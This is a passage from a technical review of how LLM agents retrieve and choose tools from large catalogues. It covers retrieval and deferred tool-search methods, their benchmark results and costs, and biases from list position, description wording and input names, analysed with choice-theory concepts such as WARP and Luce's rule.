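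The study did not run any of the APIs, and its "pass rate" only measures whether the final plan named at least one. Planning may also raise recall without improving completeness much. In the AppWorld comparison, splitting the request raised bge-base's recall from 19.0 to 41.7 per cent, but completeness only rose from 2.0 to 3.5 per cent. Although the prompt had asked the model to include implicit steps such as looking up an item, about half of the tools still missing were prerequisites of tools that the retriever had found.

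### Following the links between tools

If a language model can't infer the hidden steps from the request, the retriever could get them from the catalogue. *Tool Graph Retriever* trains a classifier to predict whether one tool depends on another, then uses these dependencies to adjust the tools' vectors. The classifier has to check every pair of tools, so a catalogue ten times as large takes a hundred times as many comparisons.

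The quality of links between tools depends on the tools' documentation. None of the MCP-Bench tools has a declared output, so Graph-of-Skills could not derive links by matching outputs to inputs, and a language model proposed 254 links instead. On AppWorld, where both methods produced links, adding the model's links lowered recall from 47.4 to 36.6 per cent.

LIBRA checks whether one tool depends on another by running both in a sandbox. It takes a value that one tool returns and passes it to the other. If the call succeeds, LIBRA restores the sandbox and repeats the call with a made-up value, or with none. It records a dependency only if the repeat fails. For tools that change the environment without returning a useful value, it calls the second tool before and after running the first.

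When a request arrives, the retriever finds the tools that match it and raises the scores of their prerequisites:

new score = max{s(u), [s(u) + Σ s(t)] / (1 + n)}

Here s(u) is the prerequisite's own score, and the sum covers the n retrieved tools that depend on it. If update_alarm scores 0.90 and login scores 0.60, login's score rises to 0.75.

LIBRA raised recall at 15 on AppWorld from 28.7 to 40.7 per cent. But of the 860 cases in which the embedding retriever had left out a gold tool, LIBRA recovered only 18 per cent, and in 65 per cent it had no link to follow. One reason is that LIBRA tests the tools before any request arrives. For example, a contact search returned no phone number in the sandbox, so LIBRA did not record that sending a text message depends on that search. LIBRA recovered a larger share of missing tools on SciToolEval (59 per cent) and BFCL (34 per cent).

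### Building a route into the shortlist

Yan and colleagues' State-Path Tool Menu learns from successful past runs and tool documentation. It builds a list of 32 tools that should include a complete sequence for getting from the request to the result. An entry tool can run on what the request supplies, bridge tools produce missing inputs, and a target tool does what the user asked. Sometimes a separate terminal tool delivers the result. In the receipt example, LookupOrder is the entry tool, CreateReceipt and GetCustomerEmail are bridge tools, and SendEmailReceipt is both the target and terminal tool.

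The system works out these roles from three measures. One is the share of a tool's inputs that the request already supplies, which is 1 for LookupOrder and 0 for SendEmailReceipt. Another is how much of one tool's input a second tool can produce. SendEmailReceipt needs a receipt and an address, so CreateReceipt and GetCustomerEmail each supply half. The third is the usual order of two tools in past runs:

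ρ(i, j) = ln[(times i came before j + 1) / (times j came before i + 1)]

If LookupOrder came before SendEmailReceipt in 19 runs and never after it, ρ is ln 20, or about 3.

The retriever fills the list one place at a time. It scores each candidate as M + λC − ηD, where M estimates whether the tool belongs on the route, C rewards a role or input that the list still lacks, D penalises overlap with tools already on it, and λ and η are constant weights. C and D change after every pick, so a second email-sending tool loses value once the list has one, while GetCustomerEmail keeps its value until a tool on the list supplies the address. A reranker then orders the first eight places so that tools producing an input come before those that use it.

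An agent solved 73.7 per cent of 304 ToolBench tasks when given a list of 32 tools from ToolBench's own retriever, and 89.8 per cent when given a new list of the same length. It solved 50 tasks only with the new list and one only with the old list. The new list included every tool in the reference route for 70.4 per cent of tasks, compared with 51.0 per cent for the old list. Extending the old retriever's list to 128 tools raised its figure to 69.1 per cent.

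Reordering the old list of tools raised success to 77.3 per cent, so order alone accounts for about 4 of the 16 points. The rest came from changing the tools or from combining better tools with better order. The researchers did not test the new tools in the old order, so these two effects cannot be separated.

The success rates on ToolBench look too high. The agent succeeded on 89.8 per cent of tasks, but only 70.4 per cent of the lists included the full reference route, so it was marked successful on at least 59 of the 304 tasks with an incomplete list. Some tasks probably have other valid routes. But a language model judges the final answers, and a lenient judge would also produce this pattern. On AppWorld, agents with incomplete lists almost never succeeded.

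Yan and colleagues had three models judge the same answers to 50 harder tasks. The table compares State-Path with the best rival under each judge.

| Judge | Best rival (%) | State-Path (%) | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-16k | 54 | 70 | 16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 72 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30 | 34 | 4 |

State-Path's lead fell from eight tasks to two under the strictest judge, GPT-5.5. A lead of two tasks out of 50 could easily be chance, though Yan and colleagues emphasise that State-Path came first under all three judges. The evidence that the lists include more complete routes is stronger, because it doesn't depend on a judge.

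The method also depends on records of past runs from the same catalogue. Without them, it found complete routes for 51.0 per cent of tasks, no more than ToolBench's own retriever. Applying link weights from ToolBench to another catalogue, without any runs from that catalogue, raised the share of complete routes only from 24.7 to 25.4 per cent.

### Scoring whole sets

State-Path judges each new tool against those already on the list. HYSET, the method of Hong and colleagues, compares complete sets. Its score for a set E of m tools and a request q is:

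score(q, E) = fit(q, E) + Σ zₐᵀ Mₘ z_b

The fit is a weighted average of how well each tool matches the request. The sum covers every pair of tools in the set, where zₐ and z_b are the learned vectors of the two tools in a pair. The learned matrix Mₘ determines how well two tools go together in a set of size m. Set size matters because, in ToolBench, a currency converter and a weather tool appear together in 0.4 per cent of two-tool sets but 23 per cent of four-tool sets.

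ToolBench's 13,860 usable APIs form about 4 × 10¹⁸ sets of up to five, too many to compare. HYSET therefore picks 15 tools by their individual scores and adds five that go well with them, which leaves only 21,699 sets. A tool outside these 20 cannot be part of any set.

On ToolBench, HYSET's completeness at 5 was 77.6 per cent, compared with 70.0 for ToolGen, the best earlier method. It fell to 67.4 per cent without the pair scores and to 73.7 when every set size used the same matrix. Unlike the earlier methods, HYSET also learns from whether an agent succeeds with its sets. When ToolGen received the same feedback, its completeness rose only to 70.9 per cent, but HYSET's lead in tasks completed narrowed to about 3 points (69.7 against 66.9 per cent). Most of the gain in completeness therefore comes from scoring sets, while part of the gain in completed tasks comes from the feedback.

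### Choosing one step at a time

The shortlist does not need to include every tool for the task at once if the retriever can replace it after each call. *TRACER* stores successful past runs as a tree, in which each branch is a sequence of calls. At each step, it finds the agent's position in the tree and ranks the tools that came next in past runs. The ranking depends on how often each tool came next and how closely the current conversation resembles the ones in those runs.

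Leaving tools off the list can enforce an order that tool descriptions don't make clear. In one banking example, an agent must unlock the account-opening tool before using it. With every tool on the list, GPT-5.4 skipped the unlocking step. At that point, TRACER listed the unlocking tool but not the account-opening tool, because no successful run had gone straight to opening the account.

On a catalogue of 128 retail and telecom tools, GPT-5.4 picked the right next tool 61.9 per cent of the time from a list of five and 57.2 per cent from the full catalogue. In that test, the researchers corrected the history after every mistake. When they left its mistakes uncorrected, the shorter list gave almost no advantage. GPT-5.4 completed 58.3 per cent of tasks with TRACER's best list length, which showed 23 per cent of the tools, and 58.2 per cent with all of them. Across three catalogue sizes and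 four list lengths, it did worse with TRACER than with the full catalogue in 8 of 12 cases. The weaker GPT-5.4-mini gained up to 15 points with TRACER on the largest catalogue.

One wrong call can take the agent to a position that no past run reached, where TRACER has to fall back on comparing descriptions. TRACER has the same problem with a new catalogue, because there are no past runs to learn from.

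### What complements do to a ranking of tools

The consistency tests in the first section check whether some ranking of single options reproduces all of a chooser's choices. A sensible chooser can fail them when options are complements. Suppose the catalogue in the receipt example also has PostReceipt, which puts a receipt on the customer's account page and needs no email address. The customer prefers email. With all five tools, the agent finds the address and calls SendEmailReceipt. If GetCustomerEmail is missing, it calls PostReceipt.

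If we consider only the delivery tools, the agent's choices violate WARP, because it chose SendEmailReceipt over PostReceipt and then PostReceipt over SendEmailReceipt. But its preference never changed. It chose PostReceipt from the second list because it couldn't use SendEmailReceipt without an address.

Retrievers have a similar problem. If the shortlist has room for three tools, the best choice is LookupOrder, CreateReceipt and PostReceipt, because emailing the receipt takes four tools. If it has room for four, the best choice is the four email tools, which don't include PostReceipt. A top-k filter cannot produce both lists from one ranking, because its top three tools are always among its top four.

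The agent's choices are consistent again if we treat whole routes, rather than single tools, as the options. The agent ranks the email route above the account-page route and takes the best route its shortlist allows. When the shortlist lacks GetCustomerEmail, the email route is unavailable, so choosing the account-page route does not violate WARP.

When a task needs several tools, an agent's preferences are harder to infer from its calls. If the tools are only substitutes, a record of the shortlist is enough to show which ones the model passed over. With complements, an observer also has to know which combinations of tools the shortlist allowed. Otherwise, when the retriever drops GetCustomerEmail, the model will seem to prefer account pages to email.

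TRACER fixes the agent's position in the task, but this solves only part of the problem. If the agent already knows the address, its choice between SendEmailReceipt and PostReceipt is a fair comparison of the two tools. Earlier in the task, the best first call can depend on which tools will be available later. To isolate menu effects, a test should therefore add or remove only tools whose output no other tool uses, such as a second tool for sending the same email.

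## What changes when the model writes the search itself?

A model that writes its own searches helps build its own shortlist. It can describe the tool it needs in wording closer to the documentation than the user's request is, and it can search again as the task goes on. But it won't search for a tool unless it detects that the task needs one. In vendors' tests, this kind of search saved many tokens. Accuracy rose a lot in some tests and not at all in another.

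### One search, step by step

Suppose again that a developer wants an agent to open a pull request on GitHub. With Anthropic's tool search, the process is as follows:

1. The application sends every tool definition to Anthropic's servers but marks most of them as deferred, which keeps them out of the prompt.
2. The model sees the user's message, a search tool and the few tools that the developer has chosen to keep loaded.
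3. The model writes a search. In one version of the search tool, this is a regular expression, a pattern that matches text. In the other, it is a plain-language query, which BM25 scores.
4. The search covers the names and descriptions of the tools and of their inputs. It returns up to five tools, or more if the model asks for more.
5. The full definitions of those tools appear in the conversation, and the model calls one or searches again.

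In Anthropic's example, the model searches for "github" and gets two tools, one that creates pull requests and one that lists issues. The other 50 or so tools stay out of the prompt.

GitHub's Copilot command-line agent works in much the same way, but only when it has more than roughly 30 tools. Below that number it loads everything, so adding one tool can hide many others from the model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes a similar switch in the agent Hermes, which starts searching when the definitions of its external tools would fill more than 10 per cent of the prompt limit. The study's April edition treated deferred loading as exclusive to Anthropic's Claude Code, but by July several other agents had their own versions.

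Products differ in what the model knows about the deferred tools before it searches.

| Product | What the model sees about deferred tools at the start |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Nothing, unless the developer adds a summary |
| Claude Agent SDK | A summary of the available tools |
| Copilot's command-line agent | That the tools exist and roughly what they are for |
| OpenAI's Responses API | The name and description of each group of tools, or of each tool outside a group |

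In OpenAI's version, the model can search just by naming a group of tools. In one example, the group "crm" contains customer and order tools. To list a customer's open orders, the model searches for "crm" and receives the deferred tool in that group. For a tool outside any group, the model already has the name and description, so the search mostly adds the list of inputs.

The tools that a search finds usually stay available. In Copilot, they stay for the rest of the conversation. According to Anthropic, in the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, they stay until the software compacts the messages in which the model found them, and then the model has to search again. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) puts 511 tools behind a search tool and keeps the list of available tools short by dropping the least recently used ones. So the shortlist can depend on what the agent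 did many steps earlier.

### Does it improve accuracy?

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that tool search raised accuracy on internal tests with many MCP tools from 49 to 74 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5 to 88.1 per cent for Opus 4.5. The newer model gained far fewer points, but search removed a similar share of each model's errors, 49 per cent for Opus 4 and 42 per cent for Opus 4.5. The announcement does not give the number of tasks or tools, and Anthropic has since released several newer generations of models.

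A newer test in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March 2026, compares the two set-ups on 250 tasks from MCP Atlas, a benchmark with 36 servers. Putting the servers behind tool search cut total token use by 47 per cent but did not change accuracy. MCP Atlas has only 220 tools, according to Ma and colleagues, so GPT-5.4 may have worked well enough with all of them in the prompt. In *ComplexMCP*, which has 315 short tool definitions, models did clearly worse when they had to search than when all the definitions were in the prompt.

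Letting the model choose which tools to load does not always work best either. When GitHub compared ways of choosing tools for Copilot, selection by embeddings scored 94.5 per cent on a measure it calls tool use coverage, compared with 87.5 per cent for selection by a language model and 69.0 per cent for a fixed list.

*Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides independent figures for recent models. The agents retrieve tools from a large, changing catalogue where old and new tools overlap and some descriptions are out of date. They must also get missing details from a simulated user. The middle columns of this table compare the tools each agent retrieved with those on the most efficient known route.

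| System | Needed tools retrieved (%) | Retrieved tools that were needed (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 90.4 | 19.9 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.5 | 19.3 | 41.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1 | 20.2 | 31.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.9 | 19.4 | 30.0 |

About four in five of the retrieved tools were not on that route, though some of them could probably have done the same job. GPT-5.5 retrieved more of the needed tools and completed more tasks when it ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the software around a model also affects the result. Even then, it failed more than half of the tasks, so finding the tools is only part of the difficulty.

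### The model's words shape the shortlist

If the developer keeps a set of tools A loaded and defers a set D, the model's menu after one search is:

A ∪ r(D, q)

Here the model writes the query q, and the search returns the set of tools r(D, q). The model's final choice is m(A ∪ r(D, q)), so the model influences the choice twice, first through q and then through m.

Fei, Zheng and Feng (2025), in *MCP-Zero*, gave an early demonstration of why the query matters. The model's request has a "server" field, for a platform or area such as a file system, and a "tool" field, for the operation and its target. The retriever compares the fields with the documentation by embeddings and combines the two similarities:

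score = (s_server × s_tool) × max(s_server, s_tool)

If the server's match score is 0.8 and the tool's is 0.6, the combined score is (0.8 × 0.6) × 0.8, or about 0.38. The model can send further requests as it works. To debug a program, for instance, it might request a tool to read the file, then one to edit it and then one to run it.

In a test using 48 tools from the API-Bank benchmark, searching with the user's message ranked the right tool first 71.6 per cent of the time in single-turn conversations and 65.1 per cent in longer ones. When the model wrote the search request instead, these figures rose to 95–97 and 90–95 per cent. The test left out the server field because API-Bank has no servers. The catalogue was tiny and the models are now old, but the gap is large. Users describe what they want to achieve, while models have read a lot of software documentation and can imitate its style.

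Good wording doesn't help with a tool that the model never thinks to ask for. This may be why MCP-Zero never produced a complete shortlist in Zhang's AppWorld comparison, where the model wrote all its requests at once and could not learn from the first results.

The model can also guess the wrong name for a tool. Suppose a user asks an agent to "file a ticket", and the catalogue has linear_create_issue, described as "Create an issue in a Linear project". A search for the pattern "ticket" finds nothing, while a search for "issue" finds the tool. Two runs of the same model on the same request could therefore produce different shortlists.

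Vendors advise developers to make their tools easy to find with these searches. Anthropic notes that a tool named search_slack_messages will come up for more requests than one named query_slack. It also recommends giving all of a service's tools the same prefix, so that one search finds them all. This helps when the model searches for the right service. But a search for "slack" may not return an equivalent tool from another messaging service, in which case the model can't compare the two.

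### Always-loaded tools have a head start

A loaded tool is on the menu from the start. A deferred tool has to pass two extra tests:

P(shown) = P(model searches) × P(tool returned, given a search)

If each of these probabilities is 0.9, the model sees the deferred tool 81 per cent of the time and the loaded one every time. Even if it always picks the deferred tool when it sees both, it will still call the loaded one 19 per cent of the time, provided the loaded tool can do the job.

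General-purpose tools are the most likely to benefit. Copilot's agent and agents built with the Claude Agent SDK always have bash, which runs commands on the computer. Such an agent may be able to open a pull request from the command line without searching for the GitHub tool. Its calls would then look like a preference for bash over the GitHub tool, even though the model never saw the GitHub tool.

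Anthropic recommends keeping the three to five most frequently used tools loaded. This saves searches, but past use then helps determine which tools the model sees next. A tool may stay popular partly because it is loaded, while a better new tool can be found only by searching. OpenAI, by contrast, generally recommends against mixing loaded and deferred functions in one session of its Agents API. Developers could measure the effect of loading by taking two equivalent tools, loading one and deferring the other, then swapping them and checking whether the model calls the loaded tool more often in both cases.

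### Searching again

A second search can make up for a poor first one. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) measured how much repeated retrieval helps in a benchmark of 1,228 tools. It compared an agent that retrieved tools once, from the user's request, with a version that retrieved again before every step. The table gives the percentage of requests for which the agent called exactly the right tools.

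| Requests | Model | Retrieve once | Retrieve before every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Claude 3.7 | 76.2 | 81.4 |
| Direct | Claude 4 | 88.6 | 93.3 |
| Indirect | Claude 3.7 | 9.3 | 29.6 |
| Indirect | Claude 4 | 3.1 | 47.2 |
| Chained | Claude 3.7 | 60.9 | 65.1 |
| Chained | Claude 4 | 81.7 | 84.9 |

Repeated retrieval helped far more with indirect requests, such as one for hotels with a "good record" instead of hotels sorted by review score, than with chained requests, in which each tool needs the output of an earlier one. A single search on indirect wording misses many of the tools. Claude 4 scored about the same on indirect requests with repeated retrieval as it did with every tool from the right subject area in the prompt (46.3 per cent). For that model, then, searching again mostly made up for what the single search had missed. Repeated retrieval also shows the model more tools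 in total, which may account for some of the gain.

The system in this test retrieved tools automatically. When the model has to start each search, it must first detect that it lacks a tool it needs, and the search tool may give it little help. In Anthropic's system, a search that matches nothing returns an empty list, which at least shows that the query failed. There is no such sign when a search returns five plausible but inferior tools.

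*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had to decide for themselves when to search. The benchmark has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools, and each task needs at least five different tool calls. An agent can search for tools that use the information it has, produce the information it needs, or do both. Each search returns up to 30 tools, and the agent can call any tool it has found so far.

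Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.1 per cent of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 63.1 per cent and GPT-5.4 51.9 per cent. Gemini 3.5 Flash searched about ten times for every tool call but solved only 52.2 per cent, so more searching was not enough by itself. The direction of the search seemed to matter more. Across the ten models, those that more often searched backwards from the wanted result were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.80. Stronger models may be better at both, so this doesn't prove that backward search causes success.

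In failed runs, 78 per cent of the calls that made no progress came after the agent had already found at least one tool that would have moved the task forward. About three quarters of these unhelpful calls went to recently retrieved tools. That alone is weak evidence of a bias towards recent tools, since an agent has good reason to use what it has just searched for. But in 45 per cent of the cases where a useful tool was available, the agent had found it more than two searches earlier. A long series of searches can therefore recreate the crowded menu of tools that deferred loading was meant to avoid.

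The models also differed in when they stopped. GPT-5.4 gave up in 77 per cent of its failures (leaving out format errors), although the prompt said that every task had a solution. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching without making a decisive call in 91 per cent of its own. In a harder version of the benchmark, the retriever replaced some useful tools with faulty substitutes. When an agent tried to finish with a wrong answer, the researchers told it to keep exploring, up to five times, but this improved most models' scores by less than 5 points. Faulty tools that returned believable wrong values did more damage than those that returned error messages, probably because the agent had no obvious reason to search again.

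### What search costs in a deployed system

*Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* describes a system that the company Arcade runs over a catalogue of about 8,200 tools, whose definitions total 1.76 million tokens. The agent starts with four tools that take up 993 tokens. It describes one or more tasks in plain language to the first, SelectTools, which returns the five best matches for each. Another runs the tool the agent picks, a third lists the available applications, and the last handles authorisation.

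Arcade tested the system on office workflows that span applications such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In 304 of 327 sessions with Codex (93 per cent), the first call to SelectTools returned every tool the workflow required. But the agent was searching only 100 tools, so that Arcade could compare the system with a fixed list of the same 100. On ToolRet's much larger catalogue, the system put every needed tool in the top ten for 45.2 per cent of requests. The 93 per cent figure therefore doesn't show how often a search over all 8,200 tools would succeed.

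The agent's first searches missed 24 required tool calls. Ten of the missing tools turned up later, when the agent described a task it had left out at first. Another 13 never appeared in any search results. Arcade attributes only one miss to the recommender and concludes that most misses came from how the agent split up the work. If so, better ranking would have helped very little.

Arcade's system lowered the total bill by 13.6 per cent compared with the fixed list, without a detectable change in task completion. With Codex, 276 of 327 sessions succeeded, against 273 with the fixed list. With Claude Code, the figures were 74 and 76 of 81. The 13.6 per cent averages a saving of 5.5 per cent for Codex, which could be chance, and 21.8 per cent for Claude Code. In the Claude Code runs, the system also replaced very long tool results with short digests, a change unrelated to finding tools. The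 bill fell by 40 per cent on the workflows chosen for their large results and by 7.9 per cent on the 21 workflows from the main set. The saving from search alone is probably closer to the lower figures.

The bill also fell by much less than the number of input tokens, which dropped by 17 per cent with Codex and 40 per cent with Claude Code. Model providers store the unchanged beginning of a prompt and charge about a tenth of the normal price to reuse it. A fixed list of tools is part of that beginning, so removing it saves less money than its length suggests.

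Each search adds a turn in which the application sends the whole conversation again. Codex workflows with one search used a median of 28 per cent less input than with the fixed list, but those with three searches used 32 per cent more, and those with four or more 44 per cent more. On 14 short lookup tasks with catalogues of 8 to 37 tools, search raised input by 22 per cent. In Arcade's cost model for a typical session, search breaks even at about 25 to 28 tools, close to the roughly 30 at which Copilot's agent starts to search.

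## Does the model choose consistently among the tools it is shown?

Models choose fairly consistently when one tool clearly suits the request better than the others. When several tools would do equally well, the choice often depends on details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the list or a few words of praise in a description. Adding an option can also change the odds that a model picks one existing option over another, but the most careful test of this effect used text classification, not tool choice.

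### Five tools for the same job

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, tested how models choose when every tool on the list can do the job. They built ten groups of five interchangeable tools from the RapidAPI collection used in ToolLLM, for tasks such as weather forecasting and language identification. They used an embedding search to find candidates for each group, had GPT-4 remove any that did a different job, and checked the groups by hand. For each group, GPT-4 also wrote 100 requests that any of the five tools could serve.

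Each model handled every request five times. The tool list rotated by one place each time, so every tool came first once. The model wrote a short piece of reasoning and then called at most one tool.

The researchers compared the resulting choices with an even split, using a measure called total variation distance:

δ = ½ × Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

Pᵢ is the share of choices that went to tool i, and K is the number of tools. Suppose five tools receive 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10 per cent of the calls. An even split would give each 20 per cent, so the differences are 30, 0, 10, 10 and 10 points. Half their sum is 30 points, so δ is 0.30, and 30 per cent of the calls would have to go to a different tool to make the split even. With five tools, δ ranges from 0 for an even split to 0.8 for a model that always calls the same tool.

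The same formula gives a position score if Pᵢ is the share of choices that went to whichever tool was in position i. The combined score is the average of the two scores.

| Model | Tool bias | Position bias | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
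| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |

The combined score is hard to interpret. A model that always calls the same tool, wherever it is on the list, scores 0.8 for tools and 0 for position, while a model that always calls the first tool scores the reverse. Both have a combined score of 0.4, although one chooses tools consistently and the other ignores them, so the separate columns are more useful. In most groups, models either favoured a particular tool or, if none stood out, relied on position.

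Most of the models favoured the same tools, with GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA the main exceptions. Among the geocoding tools, which turn addresses into coordinates, some got up to ten times as many calls as others. Rewording the system prompt changed which tools GPT-3.5 favoured, even when the requests and tools stayed the same.

### Is an even split the right standard?

Blankenstein and colleagues consider a model unbiased if it splits its calls evenly among the tools. An even split is a reasonable standard of fairness between providers, especially if they earn money from each call, but it is a poor measure of consistency. A model that calls A whenever A is on the list, and B whenever A is missing, satisfies WARP but gets the worst possible tool score. Picking at random would earn a perfect score, even though the model has no preference.

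An even split isn't always best for users either. Two weather tools may do the same job but differ in speed, price or reliability, and the user would then want the better one every time. The researchers define bias as favouring tools for reasons unrelated to their usefulness. However, they judged which tools were interchangeable from the tools' documentation, and the scores don't account for how well each tool works. The tool column may therefore include some preferences that a user would share.

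The position column is better evidence of inconsistency than the tool column. WARP treats a menu as a set, so reordering the tools doesn't create a new menu. A model with position bias may call A when A is listed first and B when B is listed first. It has then chosen each over the other from the same menu, and no ranking of the two can produce both choices.

To even out the choices, Blankenstein and colleagues propose using a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, to filter the list down to the tools that can serve the request. The system then picks one at random and gives the main model only that tool. This lowered tool bias from 0.338 to 0.108, position bias from 0.422 to 0.079 and the combined score from 0.380 to 0.094.

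The researchers tested the filter separately on 1,000 requests with eight candidates each, of which two to five were suitable. Of the tools it kept, 99.6 per cent were suitable, so the random draw would rarely pick an unsuitable one. But the filter kept only 88.6 per cent of the suitable tools, and 77.2 per cent when just two were suitable. If it always drops the same one of two suitable tools, the other gets every call.

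The method makes sense for a marketplace operator who wants to share calls among equally good tools. If the tools differ in quality, a random draw prevents the main model from choosing the better one. Even in this benchmark, one weather tool still got fewer calls than the others after the change. The researchers suggest that GPT-4.1 mini may have had trouble using it even when it was the only tool available.

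### Position matters most when tools are hard to tell apart

The models in that study are now old, but newer ones also favour certain positions. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on lists of tools that differed in only one respect. When two tools for placing an order differed only in the name of the tool or its server, all five models picked the first one listed 92 to 100 per cent of the time.

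Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, found a similar effect with two identical listings. For both GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, a tool's share of the choices was about 72 percentage points higher when it came first than when it came second. In an earlier, exploratory part of the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of two neutral listings only 21 per cent of the time, although the same model nearly always picked the first tool in the order-placing test. The direction of the bias must therefore depend partly on the prompt or the task.

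Position loses most of its influence once the tools differ in a way that matters for the request. Li and colleagues compared two email tools, one of which had an extra optional field for copying in another person. When the request didn't mention copying anyone, the models mostly picked whichever tool came first. When it did, all five models picked the tool with the extra field in every valid trial, even when that tool came second.

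Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured how the influence of position grows as options come closer in value. They asked models to choose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and risk, then swapped the positions of the two and asked again. If a model picked the same position both times, position had decided the choice. The table gives the average for seven open-weight models, whose internal scores the researchers could read.

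| The two portfolios | Choices decided by position (%) |
|---|---|
| One has a higher return and lower risk | 0 |
| One has a higher return but also higher risk | 14 |
| Both have equal value by the model's own estimated preferences | 42 |

The 42 per cent is fairly harmless, since a model that values two portfolios equally still has to pick one. The 14 per cent is more concerning because the portfolios in those pairs do differ. These percentages may not carry over to tools, because a tool's value is harder to judge than two numbers. But the pattern matches the results for tools.

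When Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing, the estimated position bias became stronger in all four and changed direction in one. Li and colleagues turned reasoning off or set it to a minimum in their main tests, so it is still unclear how much position affects the latest models when they reason at length.

### Descriptions, names and input fields

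A model usually has no information about a tool beyond its definition, so its choice should depend on the wording. For example, a description that explains the inputs is a good reason to prefer a tool. But models' choices also depend on wording that is irrelevant to the task.

In *BiasBusters*, changes to descriptions generally moved more choices than changes to names. The researchers replaced parts of the tool definitions with random text and measured the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of choices. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, scrambling the descriptions of all the tools and their inputs gave a distance of 0.45, and scrambling only the description of the most popular tool in each group gave 0.42. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools gave 0.34, but the effect ranged from the two tools trading places in one group to almost no change in another.

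The researchers also tried to predict each tool's share of the calls from seven features, such as the length of its description and its similarity to the requests. Similarity was the best single predictor, but all seven together explained less than 40 per cent of the variation for every model. When the descriptions were meaningless, the models' choices were more uneven. Models therefore have some preferences that don't come from the descriptions.

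Training data is one possible source of a model's preference for certain tools. When researchers trained Qwen3-8B further on 3.5 million tokens of text about a single language-identification tool, that tool's share of the calls rose from 0.6 to 12.8 per cent. This was still below the 20 per cent it would get from an even split.

Li and colleagues found that the names and arrangement of a tool's inputs mattered most, ahead of its description. In one test, two email tools differed only in the name of the recipient field. Renaming it from "to" to "recipient_id" cut the tool's share of choices to between 1 and 10 per cent, depending on the model, while renaming it to "receiver" left the share at 35 to 51 per cent. This is probably because "recipient_id" suggests an internal identifier, while the request supplies an email address. The drop disappeared when the field had the same description in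 both tools.

This seems to contradict *BiasBusters*, where changing only the inputs had the least effect, but *BiasBusters* scrambled the inputs' descriptions, whereas Li and colleagues changed their names and structure. Field names also matter a good deal in practice, because tools for the same job often use different ones. Li and colleagues counted 78 different sets of inputs among 169 tools called send_email in public MCP directories.

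Wang tested praise that contains no checkable information. Two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, chose between two tools whose descriptions differed only in the part under test. The four kinds of praise were superlatives (such as "A world-class weather forecast tool"), claims of popularity, expert endorsements and promises of happy users. All four together raised a tool's share by 44 points for nano and 43 for mini. A single superlative raised the share by 31 points for nano, about as much as a verifiable specification such as forecast resolution (28 points).

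Praise could also lead a model to choose an unsuitable tool. Neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, praised or not. When a numerical limit made the tool unsuitable, praise raised nano's choices of it from 16 to 51 per cent and mini's from 0 to 21 per cent. The worst case was a request involving a 300-megabyte file, for which nano chose a tool with a 5-megabyte limit 80 per cent of the time when the tool was praised and 50 per cent of the time when it wasn't.

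Putting the limits in separate fields and removing the sales language raised nano's correct choices on such tasks from 49 to 88 per cent. Most of that gain came from weakening the effect of praise, since nano already chose correctly 84 per cent of the time from ordinary prose descriptions without praise. In the exploratory part of the study, telling models that some tools were commercial partners changed the behaviour of only one model in five.

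Wang preregistered the hypotheses and the analysis, fixing them before collecting the main data, but separated numerical limits from other limits only afterwards. The results are provisional until independent raters have checked whether the praise phrases contain factual claims. On three subject areas held back for a final test, praise still raised a tool's share by 35 points for nano and 31 for mini.

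The researchers changed the listing of an existing tool, and a fixed ranking of listings could produce the same choices, so none of these results is strictly a menu effect. The choices are inconsistent only if we treat the praised and plain listings as the same tool, as a user would.

### When a third option changes the odds

A test for a menu effect has to add or remove an option and check whether IIA holds. It always does if the chooser follows Luce's rule. R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that each option has a fixed strength v and that its chance of being chosen is its share of the total strength on the menu:

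P(A) = v(A) / Σ v(j)

The sum includes every option on the menu. The odds of A against B are then v(A) / v(B), whatever else is available.

Luce's rule gives odd results when one option is a clone of another. Suppose a model is equally likely to call weather tools A and B, and a developer adds B2, which is B under another name. The three tools have equal strength, so the rule predicts that each will get a third of the calls. A's share falls from 50 to 33 per cent, even though B2 adds no real alternative. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection in 1960.

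Amos Tversky's elimination by aspects (1972) avoids the problem. The chooser picks a feature, such as hourly forecasts, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this with other features until one option is left. B and B2 have the same features, so they stay in or drop out together. A keeps its 50 per cent, and the two copies get 25 per cent each. The odds of A against B rise from even to two to one, which violates IIA but is reasonable, because B2 duplicates B and takes share only from it.

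The random draw in *BiasBusters* has the same weakness as Luce's rule. It gives every suitable tool the same chance of being picked, so a provider can get more calls by listing copies of its tool. If two providers offer one suitable tool each, each gets half the calls. If one of them adds a copy, its share rises to two thirds.

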